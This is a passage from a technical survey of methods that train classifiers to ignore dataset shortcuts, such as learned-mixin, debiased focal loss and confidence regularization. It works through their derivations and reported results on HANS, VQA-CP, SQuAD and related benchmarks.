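The original objection was that the two models are not conditionally independent given the label. Another way to address it is to train them to be conditionally independent. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small model and a large one together, without a gate and without specifying the shortcut in advance. Each model produces features, and its own classifier predicts the label as well as it can from those features alone. The method then multiplies the two classifiers' predictions, with a correction for the class prior. If both sets of features contain the same information, the product counts it twice and the loss rises, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

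On VQA-CP, accuracy was 68.44% with this constraint and 59.10% without it. Both results used a stronger main expert than the 2019 experiments did. The constraint raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on HANS and slightly reduced it on a set of animal photographs.

Recent work on images and text also varies the correction by input. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, argue that counting questions need their own bias expert because the bias in counting comes largely from the image. They assign separate bias experts to counting questions, yes/no questions and the rest, so the designer makes part of the choice that learned-mixin leaves to training. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) is closer to learned-mixin's gate because it uses a learned router to choose, for each example, between an ordinary expert and experts trained against image or text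 shortcuts.

### The lost guarantee

A trainable gate gives up PoE's known population optimum, as Xiong and colleagues note. For any given gate, the best main expert satisfies

p_k ∝ P(k | x) / b_k^g(x).

In the running example, the main expert should predict 0.72 for "yes" if the gate is 0.5, 0.63 if it is 1, and 0.42 if it is 2. The combined prediction is 0.8 in all three cases, so the training loss is the same, even though only a gate of 1 removes exactly the shortcut's contribution.

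This matters even where learned-mixin works well. On the Dependent dataset, for examples with an informative token, a gate of about 1.45 would have raised the bias expert's probability from 0.79 to the correct 0.90. The average gate of 1.91 raises it to 0.96, which overstates how reliable the shortcut is.

Calibrating the bias expert is also less useful with a gate. If temperature scaling halves the bias expert's logits, a gate twice as large restores them. This fits Xiong and colleagues' results for learned-mixin with an entropy penalty. Temperature scaling left its accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric almost unchanged (59.8% to 60.0%). On HANS, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.2%, a drop within the variation between runs, while the three methods without a gate all improved.

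The training loss can also reach its minimum with a gate of zero, which leaves the main expert at 0.8, with the shortcut fully included. Clark and colleagues found gates close to zero on some of their datasets, so they added the entropy penalty.

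## Why the gate can switch the bias expert off, and what the entropy penalty does

Nothing in the training loss makes the gate match how reliable the shortcut is. The main expert receives the whole input, including the shortcut, and can compensate for any value of the gate by changing its own predictions.

### Why the loss does not determine the gate

Learned-mixin adds g log b to the main expert's log-probabilities. For any number c,

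log p + g log b = (log p + c log b) + (g − c) log b.

The right-hand side describes another model of the same kind, whose main expert includes the extra term c log b and whose gate is smaller by c. Both models make the same combined prediction on every example, so they have the same loss. The number c can be negative and can vary between examples, as long as the new gate g − c is not negative.

The argument requires only that the main expert can compute log b from its own input. A large network that reads both sentences can easily reproduce a linear classifier based on word overlap. A gate on response pairs has the same problem if the reward model can reproduce the bias expert's margin.

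In the running example, the main expert's log-odds must equal 1.39 − 0.85g. The table gives the results for four values of the gate g. Its last column is the entropy of the gated bias prediction, which the entropy penalty acts on.

| Gate | Bias expert's 0.7 counts as | Main expert's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy of the combined prediction | Entropy of the gated bias prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
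| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.500 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.07 |

The main expert is as biased as ordinary training would make it when the gate is 0, and it assigns almost all its probability to "no" when the gate is 5.

The loss would determine the gate if the main expert could not see the shortcut. Take a second kind of question, with the same remaining evidence but the opposite shortcut value, so that the bias expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. If the independence assumption holds, the correct log-odds for these questions are 0.54 − 0.85 = −0.31. A main expert that cannot see the shortcut must output the same log-odds u for both kinds of question, so

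u + 0.85g = 1.39 and u − 0.85g = −0.31.

The only solution is u = 0.54 and g = 1, which is the product-of-experts (PoE) solution. If the main expert sees the shortcut, it can output a different u for each kind of question, so any value of g gives a solution.

Statisticians face the same problem when they add a deep network to a simple regression term they want to interpret. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network captured almost all of the linear effect the simple term was supposed to represent. The data determined the sum of the two parts but not each part's share.

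Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used learned-mixin with an entropy penalty to detect toxic tweets, with a bias expert that counted swear words. The combined model reached 94.17% accuracy on ordinary test data, almost the same as the 94.21% from ordinary training, but the main expert alone reached only 89.65%. A good fit by the combined model is therefore weak evidence of how well the main expert will perform once the designer discards the bias expert.

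### Gates near zero

Clark and colleagues found that the gate shrank toward zero in question answering. For SQuAD, their bias expert scored each sentence of the passage by the words it shared with the question and gave every word in a sentence the same score. The gate averaged 0.13, which would turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.53. Learned-mixin scored 42.25 F1 on Adversarial SQuAD, against 42.54 without debiasing. On TriviaQA-CP with questions about locations held out, the gate averaged 0.25, and the score was again no better than without debiasing.

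The gate does not always collapse. It stayed well above zero on the informative examples in the synthetic data and on many questions in VQA-CP, and it averaged 7.42 when Ko and colleagues trained BERT on answers from the first sentence. Many gates give the same loss, so which one training reaches must depend on how training proceeds. Clark and colleagues do not explain why the gate collapses on some datasets and not others.

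One conjecture is that the strength of the bias expert decides whether the gate switches it off. In the first-sentence experiment, every training answer was where the bias expert predicted, so a larger gate reduced the loss before the main expert had learned much. On the full SQuAD training set, word matching can at best find the right sentence, and the main expert may soon do better without it.

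Two other results fit this conjecture, although neither study reports gate values. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT only on answers that contained a word from the question, then tested it on answers at least three words after the nearest shared word. Learned-mixin with a fixed rule as the bias expert scored 59.66 F1, close to the 60.75 from ordinary training, while a trained bias expert raised the score to 65.09. Zhou and colleagues tried a bias expert that received only the estimated dialect of a tweet. The main expert's false positive rate on tweets in African American English barely changed, from 16.84% to 16.07%. Either a collapsed gate or a bias expert that captured little of the problem would produce this result.

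The gate's input may also matter. In question answering, Clark and colleagues computed the gate from a pooled summary of the question and passage embeddings. If this summary doesn't indicate when the bias expert is right, the best gate may be one that is low on every example. An experiment could test both conjectures by varying the bias expert's strength and the gate's input separately.

### What the entropy penalty changes

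The entropy penalty adds the following term to the loss:

λ · H(softmax(g(x) log b)).

H is the entropy, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. When the gate is zero, the gated bias prediction is uniform and the penalty is largest. A larger gate sharpens the prediction and reduces the penalty.

With the penalty, the average gate rose from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on TriviaQA-CP with location questions held out. The table gives the scores Clark and colleagues report, with the shifted test set first in each cell and ordinary test data second. The scores are F1 for SQuAD, exact match for TriviaQA-CP and accuracy for HANS.

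| Shifted test set | No debiasing | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin +H | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 / 80.61 | 42.25 / 80.39 | 51.84 / 75.94 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations held out | 41.23 / 59.27 | 41.15 / 61.64 | 47.77 / 57.74 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people held out | 39.69 / 55.26 | 41.31 / 56.08 | 44.37 / 54.83 | 0.2 |
| HANS, with BERT | 62.40 / 84.24 | 64.00 / 84.29 | 66.15 / 83.97 | 0.03 |
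| HANS, with a recurrent network | 50.58 / 78.73 | 51.65 / 78.05 | 53.35 / 74.50 | 0.03 |

The penalty raised every score on shifted test data and lowered every score on ordinary test data. Any debiasing is expected to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. On the synthetic Indicator dataset, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 81.35% to 77.65% where the shortcut still worked and raised it from 76.29% to 76.77% where the shortcut failed. The two scores were then almost equal, as they should be when a model no longer uses the shortcut.

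On VQA-CP, the penalty raised accuracy from 48.69% to 52.05%. Clark and colleagues do not report its effect on ordinary data, but *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) does. On VQA v2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, accuracy was 63.26% without the penalty and 56.35% with it. Most of the loss came from yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.16% to 65.06%. The gain on VQA-CP came mostly from questions with numerical answers, where accuracy rose from 14.61% to 31.12%. Accuracy on yes/no questions did not improve, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose only from 45.58% to 46.97%.

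Such a large loss is avoidable. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists two later debiasing methods at 63.54% and 64.96% on VQA v2.

### Over-subtraction

The penalty has no term that stops the gate from becoming too large. Differentiating the entropy with respect to the gate gives

dH/dg = −g · Var(log b),

where the variance is over the labels, weighted by the gated bias prediction. This is negative for every positive gate unless the bias expert is uniform, so a larger gate always reduces the penalty. The cross-entropy doesn't counteract this, because it stays at 0.500 in the running example whatever the gate. For an unrestricted model, any positive λ, however small, therefore favors an infinite gate and a main expert that gives "yes" a probability of zero.

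In practice, λ affects how quickly the gate grows, and training stops before the gate can grow without limit. The main expert's capacity also limits the gate, because the main expert has to cancel g log b precisely and any error in its estimate of log b is multiplied by g. With a finite network, these errors eventually increase the cross-entropy by more than the penalty falls.

The penalty is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, because the derivative also contains a factor of g, which is small once the gate has collapsed. The softplus function weakens the penalty's effect on such a gate further. In the running example, the penalty's gradient with respect to the gate's input w · h is about 20 times smaller at a gate of 0.13 than at 0.69, the gate's value when w · h is zero.

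A large average gate doesn't prove over-subtraction. Clark and colleagues think the gates above 5 probably reflect a very weak bias expert, whose scores the model can safely multiply. If the shortcut justified a probability of 0.70 but the bias expert gave only 0.54, a gate of 5.16 would be about right. With an accurate bias expert, the same gate would subtract about five times as much as the shortcut justified.

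The penalty's effect on individual gates is more worrying. In the VQA-CP examples that Clark and colleagues show, it raised the gate even where the bias expert was wrong. The gate rose from 0.17 to 1.95 for "How many birds?", where the bias expert's answer of "2" was wrong, but only from 5.61 to 5.89 for "How many animals?", where "2" was correct. The penalty thus weakened the distinction the gate was meant to make between correct and incorrect bias predictions, and the main expert again had to compensate for the bias expert's errors.

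On VQA-CP, over-subtraction can raise the score because the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, tested this with a main expert that received only the image and so could not learn a shortcut from question to answer. Learned-mixin with the penalty still raised its accuracy by a large margin. Han and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to penalizing answers that are common in the training data.

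Part of that gain could occur even with a gate of 1, because the product formula omits the class prior, so the main expert's output leaves out how common each answer is. But Han and colleagues also penalized the most common answers more directly, with a training step that taught the model to avoid its own most confident answers. Combined with learned-mixin and the penalty, this step matched the VQA-CP accuracy of a method that used extra annotations, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell drastically. A higher VQA-CP score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image better.

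### Choosing the weight

The weights that Clark and colleagues selected range from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, a factor of 400. The weight for VQA-CP was 0.36. They chose each weight by the model's score on the shifted test set, which they call an important caveat. They could not have found the right value from the training loss.

In their 2020 work on mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues set aside shifted examples for choosing the weight. They used 40,000 questions from the VQA-CP test set and 4,400 hard pairs from MNLI. They also built a dataset of animal photographs in which the background is the shortcut. Snakes, for example, are usually photographed against the ground. The table gives accuracy on shifted and ordinary test data, averaged over ten runs. For the photographs, the shifted set contains those with the most misleading backgrounds.

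| Shifted test set | No debiasing | Mixed capacity ensemble | Learned-mixin +H | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.65 / 76.95 | 68.44 / 74.03 | 70.32 / 70.78 | 0.24 |
| MNLI-hard | 75.62 / 84.28 | 77.58 / 83.28 | 79.78 / 76.90 | 0.1 |
| Animal photographs | 78.42 / 90.70 | 80.01 / 90.05 | 87.71 / 78.38 | 0.1 |

The last two rows show signs of over-subtraction. With learned-mixin +H, the main expert was more accurate on the hard MNLI pairs (79.78%) than on the full test set that contains them (76.90%). Given the sizes of the two sets, it was right on only about 75% of the remaining pairs, whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 91% for a model without debiasing. Merely ignoring the shortcut should not make accuracy lower on these pairs than on the hard ones. The same reversal is larger on the animal photographs.

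The way the weight was chosen probably contributed to this. MNLI-hard contains only pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and the same model served as the bias expert. The main expert therefore gains on every pair by avoiding the bias expert's answer, on the separate development set as well as the test set. This would not work on HANS, where the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates.

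A designer can check for over-subtraction without a shifted test set by splitting ordinary held-out data by whether the bias expert gets each example right. If the main expert does worse on the examples the bias expert gets right, λ is probably too high. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so a small gap is weak evidence.

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) used a similar split to study six shortcuts in SQuAD. On average, learned-mixin with the entropy penalty narrowed the gap between the groups more than the other two methods they tested, but it was difficult to tune. A penalty weight of 0.4 worked best with their bias experts, whereas Clark and colleagues had used 2.0 on the same training data. Learned-mixin took 60,000 to 100,000 steps to train, while ordinary training converged within 10,000.

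The debiased models also scored between 6.4 and 21.4 F1 points below the baseline of 67.8 on NaturalQuestions, a different question-answering dataset. The drop was smallest for the shortcut on which Mikula and colleagues had tuned the method. They ran each experiment only once, so individual figures are uncertain, but all six scores were below the baseline.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided learned-mixin in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* because it could be unstable. They cite Clark and colleagues for this and do not test it themselves, so their choice is not independent evidence of instability.

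### Simpler ways to control the gate

The simplest alternative is a fixed gate. Fixing the gate at 1 gives PoE, which scored 47.17 on Adversarial SQuAD and 78.63 on ordinary SQuAD. That is about half of learned-mixin +H's gain on Adversarial SQuAD, with less than half its loss on ordinary SQuAD, and there is no λ to tune. Any other fixed gate acts as a temperature for the bias expert, so a designer can choose it by calibration, as Xiong and colleagues do, without shifted data. A fixed gate can't adjust to individual inputs, but it makes the population optimum unique again.

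A designer who wants some adjustment could limit the gate to values between 0.5 and 2, which would keep the main expert's output in the running example between 0.72 and 0.42. The loss still wouldn't determine the gate within that range, and an entropy penalty would push it to the upper limit. The designer could also replace the entropy penalty with λ(g − 1)². Among gates with the same cross-entropy, this penalty is smallest at g = 1 for any positive λ, so the exact value of λ should matter less. None of these studies tested either option.

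Mikula and colleagues instead rescaled the probabilities from their bias experts to a lower maximum, because these were often close to 1, which forced the main expert to avoid correct answers. They give this maximum as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The maximum does not bound the gate, so a gate of 5 would still raise a two-label probability of 0.8 to 0.999.

Hiding the shortcut from the gate does not solve the problem either, because the gate could still be zero on every input and the main expert could still see the shortcut and learn it. The shortcut has to be hidden from the main expert.

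One such restriction, used in regression models, removes from the network's last features whatever a linear function of the simple term's inputs can predict. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that the simple linear part is then identifiable. In a toy example from *deepregression* (2021), the outcome is twice the input plus noise, and this restriction recovers the factor of 2 even though the network receives the same input. In debiasing, however, the main expert would lose some of the evidence it needs. Real evidence usually correlates with the shortcut because both predict the label, and the restriction would assign their shared part to the shortcut.

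Mixed capacity ensembles instead restrict the main expert by requiring each model to predict the label well by itself, so neither can adjust its output to compensate for the other. If both models in the running example used the shortcut, the large one would predict 0.8 and the small one 0.7. Their product would be 0.90, which would raise the cross-entropy from 0.500 to 0.549. If the large model's features excluded the shortcut, it would predict 0.63, and the product would be the correct 0.8.

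The method gained less on the shifted test sets than learned-mixin +H but lost much less on ordinary data. It has its own weight, on the small model's separate loss, but Clark and colleagues used 0.2 for every dataset. Training took about 1.3 to 2 times as long. The small model must also be clearly weaker than the large one, because when both had the same capacity, the results were often worse than without debiasing.

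## Weighting examples instead of combining predictions: debiased focal loss

Debiased focal loss (DFL) leaves the main expert's prediction unchanged and uses the bias expert only to weight the training examples. It adapts focal loss, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced for images in which background regions vastly outnumber objects. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the model's own probability of the correct label, so the many examples the model already classifies well contribute little to the loss.

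Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced the model's own probability in the weight with the bias expert's:

loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y.

Focal loss reduces an example's weight once the model has learned it, however it did so, while DFL reduces the weight only if the shortcut predicts the example's label. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) applies ordinary focal loss to language inference, which avoids having to identify the shortcut but also reduces the weight of examples the model learned without it.

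The parameter γ controls how strongly the loss reweights examples. A γ of 0 gives ordinary training, and a γ of 1 gives the plain reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested.

| Bias expert's probability of the correct label | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The weight does not depend on how well the main expert is doing. Suppose there are two labels, and the bias expert gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while the main expert gives it only 0.1. Under product of experts (PoE), the combined prediction is 0.5, so the correct label's logit still gets an upward push of 0.5. Under DFL with γ = 2, the push is only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. DFL barely corrects a serious mistake by the main expert if the shortcut gives the right answer.

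### The population optimum

Among inputs that look exactly like x, a share P(k | x) has label k, and each of those examples has weight (1 − b_k)^γ. Their average loss is the sum over labels of

−P(k | x) · (1 − b_k)^γ · log p_k.

This is a cross-entropy with reweighted label frequencies, so it is lowest when the main expert matches them:

p_k ∝ P(k | x) · (1 − b_k)^γ.

In the running example, γ = 1 gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "no", so the main expert's probability of "yes" is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. With two labels, γ = 1 always gives the same probability as PoE. The probability falls to 0.42 at γ = 2 and 0.24 at γ = 3.

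With three labels, the two methods differ. Suppose the bias expert predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how much each method raises the second and third labels relative to the first. The last column gives the main expert's optimum when the shortcut is the only evidence in the input. A main expert that doesn't rely on the shortcut should then be undecided.

| Method | Relative correction | Optimum without other evidence |
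|---|---|---|
| PoE | 1 : 3.5 : 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| DFL, γ = 1 | 1 : 2.7 : 3 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.20 |
| DFL, γ = 2 | 1 : 7.1 : 9 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.30 |
| DFL, γ = 3 | 1 : 19 : 27 | 0.10, 0.53, 0.38 |

No value of γ makes all three equal. The first two are equal at a γ of about 1.3, and the last two at about 5.9. Because 1 − b is close to 1 for every unlikely label, DFL barely distinguishes a label at 0.2 from one at 0.1. This is also why reweighting gained so little on the synthetic Excluder dataset. The problem grows with the number of labels. If the bias expert gives one of 100 positions in a passage a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest evenly, PoE corrects for that position by a factor of 5.2 relative to the others, and DFL with γ = 1 by a factor of 1.04.

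A different weight removes this limitation. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which searches trained networks for less biased subnetworks, weights each example inversely to the size of its group, the examples that share its label and shortcut value. In the balanced setting the paper considers, this weight is proportional to 1/b_y. By the derivation above, the optimum for any number of labels is then P(k | x)/b_k, the same as for PoE. The drawback is that these weights have no upper limit, whereas DFL's never exceed 1. With ten classes and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, an example that breaks the shortcut counts 171 times as much as one that follows it, compared with 20 times for DFL at γ = 1.

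### Results with BERT and with a weaker model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default. With BERT, DFL raised accuracy on HANS from 61.88% to 69.26%, compared with 66.31% for PoE. They then tried five values of γ and selected 3, which gave 71.95%. HANS has no development set, so they chose γ on the test data. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell from 84.51% to 83.95% at γ = 2 and 82.76% at γ = 3.

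Averaging their results over the three types of HANS template shows where the gain came from:

| Training | Pairs where the shortcut is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 25.4 |
| PoE | 96.0 | 36.6 |
| DFL, γ = 2 | 90.0 | 48.5 |

DFL gained twice as much as PoE where the shortcut fails and lost more than three times as much where the shortcut works. This may be because DFL's formula corrects for the bias more strongly. The bias expert for HANS mainly separated "entailment" from the other two labels. If it gives "entailment" a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each, PoE raises the others by a factor of 4.7 relative to "entailment", and DFL with γ = 2 raises them by a factor of 8.0. DFL's advantage on HANS may therefore come more from a stronger correction than from a better method.

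The choice of main expert mattered more on SNLI, where the bias expert read only the hypothesis:

| Main expert | Training | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.53 | 80.53 |
| BERT | PoE | 90.11 | 82.15 |
| BERT | DFL | 89.57 | 83.01 |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.24 | 68.91 |
| InferSent | PoE | 80.35 | 73.69 |
| InferSent | DFL | 73.54 | 73.05 |

With DFL, InferSent lost 10.7 points on the ordinary test set and gained 4.1 on the hard one, and PoE did better on both. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues increased γ, InferSent's accuracy fell on the ordinary set but rose on SNLI-hard over a wide range of values. They note that the trade-off is worst for weak models. A pretrained model like BERT can probably learn the task from the examples that keep their weight, whereas InferSent needs more of the data. With DFL, BERT gained 7.5 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lost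 2.9 on ordinary data. Its gain on FEVER-Symmetric with PoE was larger, at 9.8 points.

### The case for weighting

DFL's strongest point is its simplicity. It has no gate that training could shrink to zero, and with a frozen bias expert the weights are fixed before the main expert's training starts. Its single parameter has a default that worked on three datasets without tuning. The loss also applies to the main expert's own predictions, so monitoring it tracks the model that will be used, unlike with PoE or learned-mixin.

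Training is stable in this sense, but the results still vary. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for DFL's average score on HANS over four runs. The standard deviation reached 9.2 points on one type of pair where the shortcut fails, but runs that did better on those pairs apparently did worse on the others, which kept the average stable. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, reimplemented DFL and PoE and trained each with five random seeds. On pairs with shuffled word overlap where the shortcut fails, DFL scored 67.4% with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and PoE scored 65.3% with a standard deviation of 4.8. Some of their other DFL and PoE runs, which used a bias expert trained on a small sample of the data, did not converge.

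### Several bias experts at once

As with PoE, correcting one shortcut does not reliably correct others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists interactions between shortcuts as an open problem for large language models.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues correct several shortcuts at once by multiplying the bias experts' predictions for PoE and averaging their outputs for DFL. The table gives the change in BERT's accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

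| Bias experts | PoE: hard MNLI / HANS | DFL: hard MNLI / HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | +1.7 / −1.5 | +1.4 / −1.2 |
| Word overlap and syntax | +0.4 / +4.4 | +0.1 / +7.4 |
| Both | +1.1 / +6.2 | +0.8 / +7.2 |

Averaging avoids counting the same cue twice, since two bias experts that both output 0.7 still average 0.7. But an uninformative bias expert dilutes the others. If one expert gives the correct label 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, averaging their logits yields 0.75. At γ = 2, this raises the example's weight from 0.01 to 0.06, about six times as much, even though one shortcut still predicts the label well.

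Multiplying the weights has the opposite problem, because three bias experts that each output 0.5 reduce an example's weight to one eighth. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried this with bias experts for word overlap, the hypothesis and sentence length. BERT's accuracy on HANS fell from 63.8% to 54.6%. A product of all the experts gave 61.5%. Multiplication may not explain the whole drop, since reweighting for sentence length alone reduced accuracy to 56.9%. Combining three separately reweighted models worked best, at 72.5%, but it requires running all three models for every prediction, and ensembles often beat single models anyway.

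In question answering, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, found that 61.9% of SQuAD questions could be answered by at least one of four bias experts, but only 3.4% by all four. They therefore reduce an example's weight only if every bias expert gets it right. For a model trained on Natural Questions, exact-match accuracy rose from 63.66% to 64.90% on ordinary data and from 33.99% to 35.71% on average over six other datasets. The model also learned from a teacher's soft predictions, so the weights may not account for the whole gain. To preserve training data, their formula corrects less for shortcuts that solve much of the dataset. This makes sense for improving general accuracy, but not for removing one strong shortcut.

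### Weights without a known shortcut

Later versions of DFL still weight examples but change what the auxiliary model learns. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) train it to predict whether the main model will answer correctly, using the main model's internal representation and no task labels. If it predicts the outcome confidently and correctly, the example gets less weight, on the theory that predictable success or failure comes from a simple feature.

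This can remove real evidence along with the shortcut, as the running example shows. Suppose the main model answers "yes" and the auxiliary model assigns probability d to that answer being right. At γ = 1, examples labeled "yes" have weight 1 − d and examples labeled "no" have weight d. If the auxiliary model has learned only the shortcut, d is 0.7 and the optimum is 0.63, as with DFL. If it has learned everything the main model has, d is 0.8 and the optimum is 0.5, which favors neither answer.

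Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND on social biases with BERT. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, it reduced the gap in true positive rates between two dialect groups from 0.267 to 0.240, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. A version whose auxiliary model learned to predict the dialect reduced the gap to 0.124 with a similar loss of accuracy. When classifying occupations from biographies, BLIND left the corresponding gender gap unchanged but improved some other fairness measures. The auxiliary model's predictions of the main model's success were right 76% of the time on tweets and 85% on biographies. Always predicting success would have done nearly as well, because the main models were right about 76% and 83% of the time. BLIND therefore probably works much like the original focal loss, by reducing the weight of examples the model already gets right.

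In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) assume instead that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. They train a biased classifier with a loss that emphasizes the examples it already predicts well, so it concentrates on the shortcut. At the same time, they train a second classifier using DFL's weight with an exponent of at most 1. The table gives accuracy on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In Colored MNIST the shortcut is the color of a handwritten digit, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10 it is a type of image distortion.

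| Training images that break the shortcut | Colored MNIST: ordinary / weighted | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.92 / 85.24 | 67.57 / 66.75 |
| 10% | 91.24 / 85.35 | 57.11 / 61.26 |
| 5% | 85.48 / 86.14 | 46.89 / 55.63 |
| 2% | 73.28 / 83.80 | 34.90 / 43.66 |
| 1% | 59.41 / 80.03 | 28.22 / 35.17 |
| 0.5% | 43.70 / 71.63 | 22.26 / 27.30 |

Weighting helps most when counterexamples are rare, and on Colored MNIST it hurts performance when they are common. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is then no easier to learn than the digit, so the biased classifier's mistakes no longer show which examples should get more weight.

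These methods use the bias expert mainly to sort examples, so its calibration matters less than in PoE, and overconfidence can help. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that removing counterexamples from the bias expert's training data improved the main expert.

### Dependence on examples that break the shortcut

The main weakness of DFL is that it relies on the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In MNLI, only about 11% of the examples that the word-overlap rule covers contradict it. If the bias expert is accurate and treats the task as a choice between "entailment" and "not entailment", these examples get half of the total weight at γ = 1, 89% at γ = 2 and 99% at γ = 3. Because more than half of them also fit the negation shortcut, the main expert could learn that shortcut instead when γ is large.

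Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) show the effect of losing training data in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They reweighted examples using a copy of BERT trained on a small sample. On question pairs with different meanings, the F1 score rose from 17.6 to 69.9 on PAWS but fell from 92.9 to 86.7 on ordinary QQP. They then moved the bias expert's predictions gradually toward uniform during training, so that all examples counted more equally by the end. This raised F1 on QQP to 88.6 but lowered it on PAWS to 61.8.

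Weighting cannot help if the training data contain no counterexamples, because every example gets a similar small weight. This only rescales the loss, and the main expert still learns the shortcut. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) removed the counterexamples they could identify from four datasets and found that standard debiasing methods brought little or no improvement. Putting a few counterexamples back helped considerably, but further gains required many more.

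Even with enough counterexamples, weights can lose their effect during long training, because a network that fits every training label has a loss near zero on each example, whatever the weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights changed standard networks early in training but usually made no visible difference after enough passes through the data. Regularization restored part of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical account of these findings in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the experiments with consistent results. The studies of DFL do not show the weights losing their effect. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT for only three passes, and InferSent still changed by more than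 ten points after twenty passes. A designer who trains for much longer should check that the weights still matter.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned language models still learn shortcuts when fine-tuned on MNLI. The paper proposes decomposing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's parameters and discarding the smallest components, which requires no example weights or retraining. This narrowed the gap between ordinary and shortcut-breaking examples for every model and dataset tested and lowered accuracy by less than two points, although the improvement on MNLI was modest. The method has a limit similar to DFL's, because there is nothing to separate if fine-tuning taught the model only the shortcut.

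## Softening the targets: confidence regularization

PoE, learned-mixin and DFL all reduce what the main expert learns from examples the shortcut already predicts well. Utama and colleagues object that this wastes data and lowers accuracy on ordinary test sets. Their alternative, confidence regularization, gives every example the same weight but makes the targets less confident where the shortcut predicts the label well.

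One PoE model, trained on MNLI to avoid the word-overlap shortcut, lost ordinary accuracy largely on examples the bias expert solves. Adding the bias expert back at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the original poor score on HANS.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, separately support the complaint. They took examples that BERT and a bias expert both got right, and removed one word at a time to measure how much each model relied on it. On about a third of these examples in MNLI, and up to about half in FEVER, BERT relied on clearly different words from the bias expert. In one MNLI pair, the bias expert relied mostly on the word "never", while BERT also relied on "worked" in the premise. Reducing the influence of such examples may be unnecessary, although Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that BERT could be using a different shortcut.

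### Flattening the teacher's predictions

The method has five steps:

1. Train a bias expert on the shortcut.
2. Train a teacher on the same data with ordinary cross-entropy. It has the same architecture as the main expert and is as biased as any ordinary model.
3. For each training example, take β, the bias expert's probability of the correct label.
4. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities t_k to the power 1 − β and renormalize. The target for label k is s_k = t_k^(1−β) / (t₁^(1−β) + … + t_K^(1−β)).
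5. Train the main expert on these targets by minimizing −(s₁ log p₁ + … + s_K log p_K).

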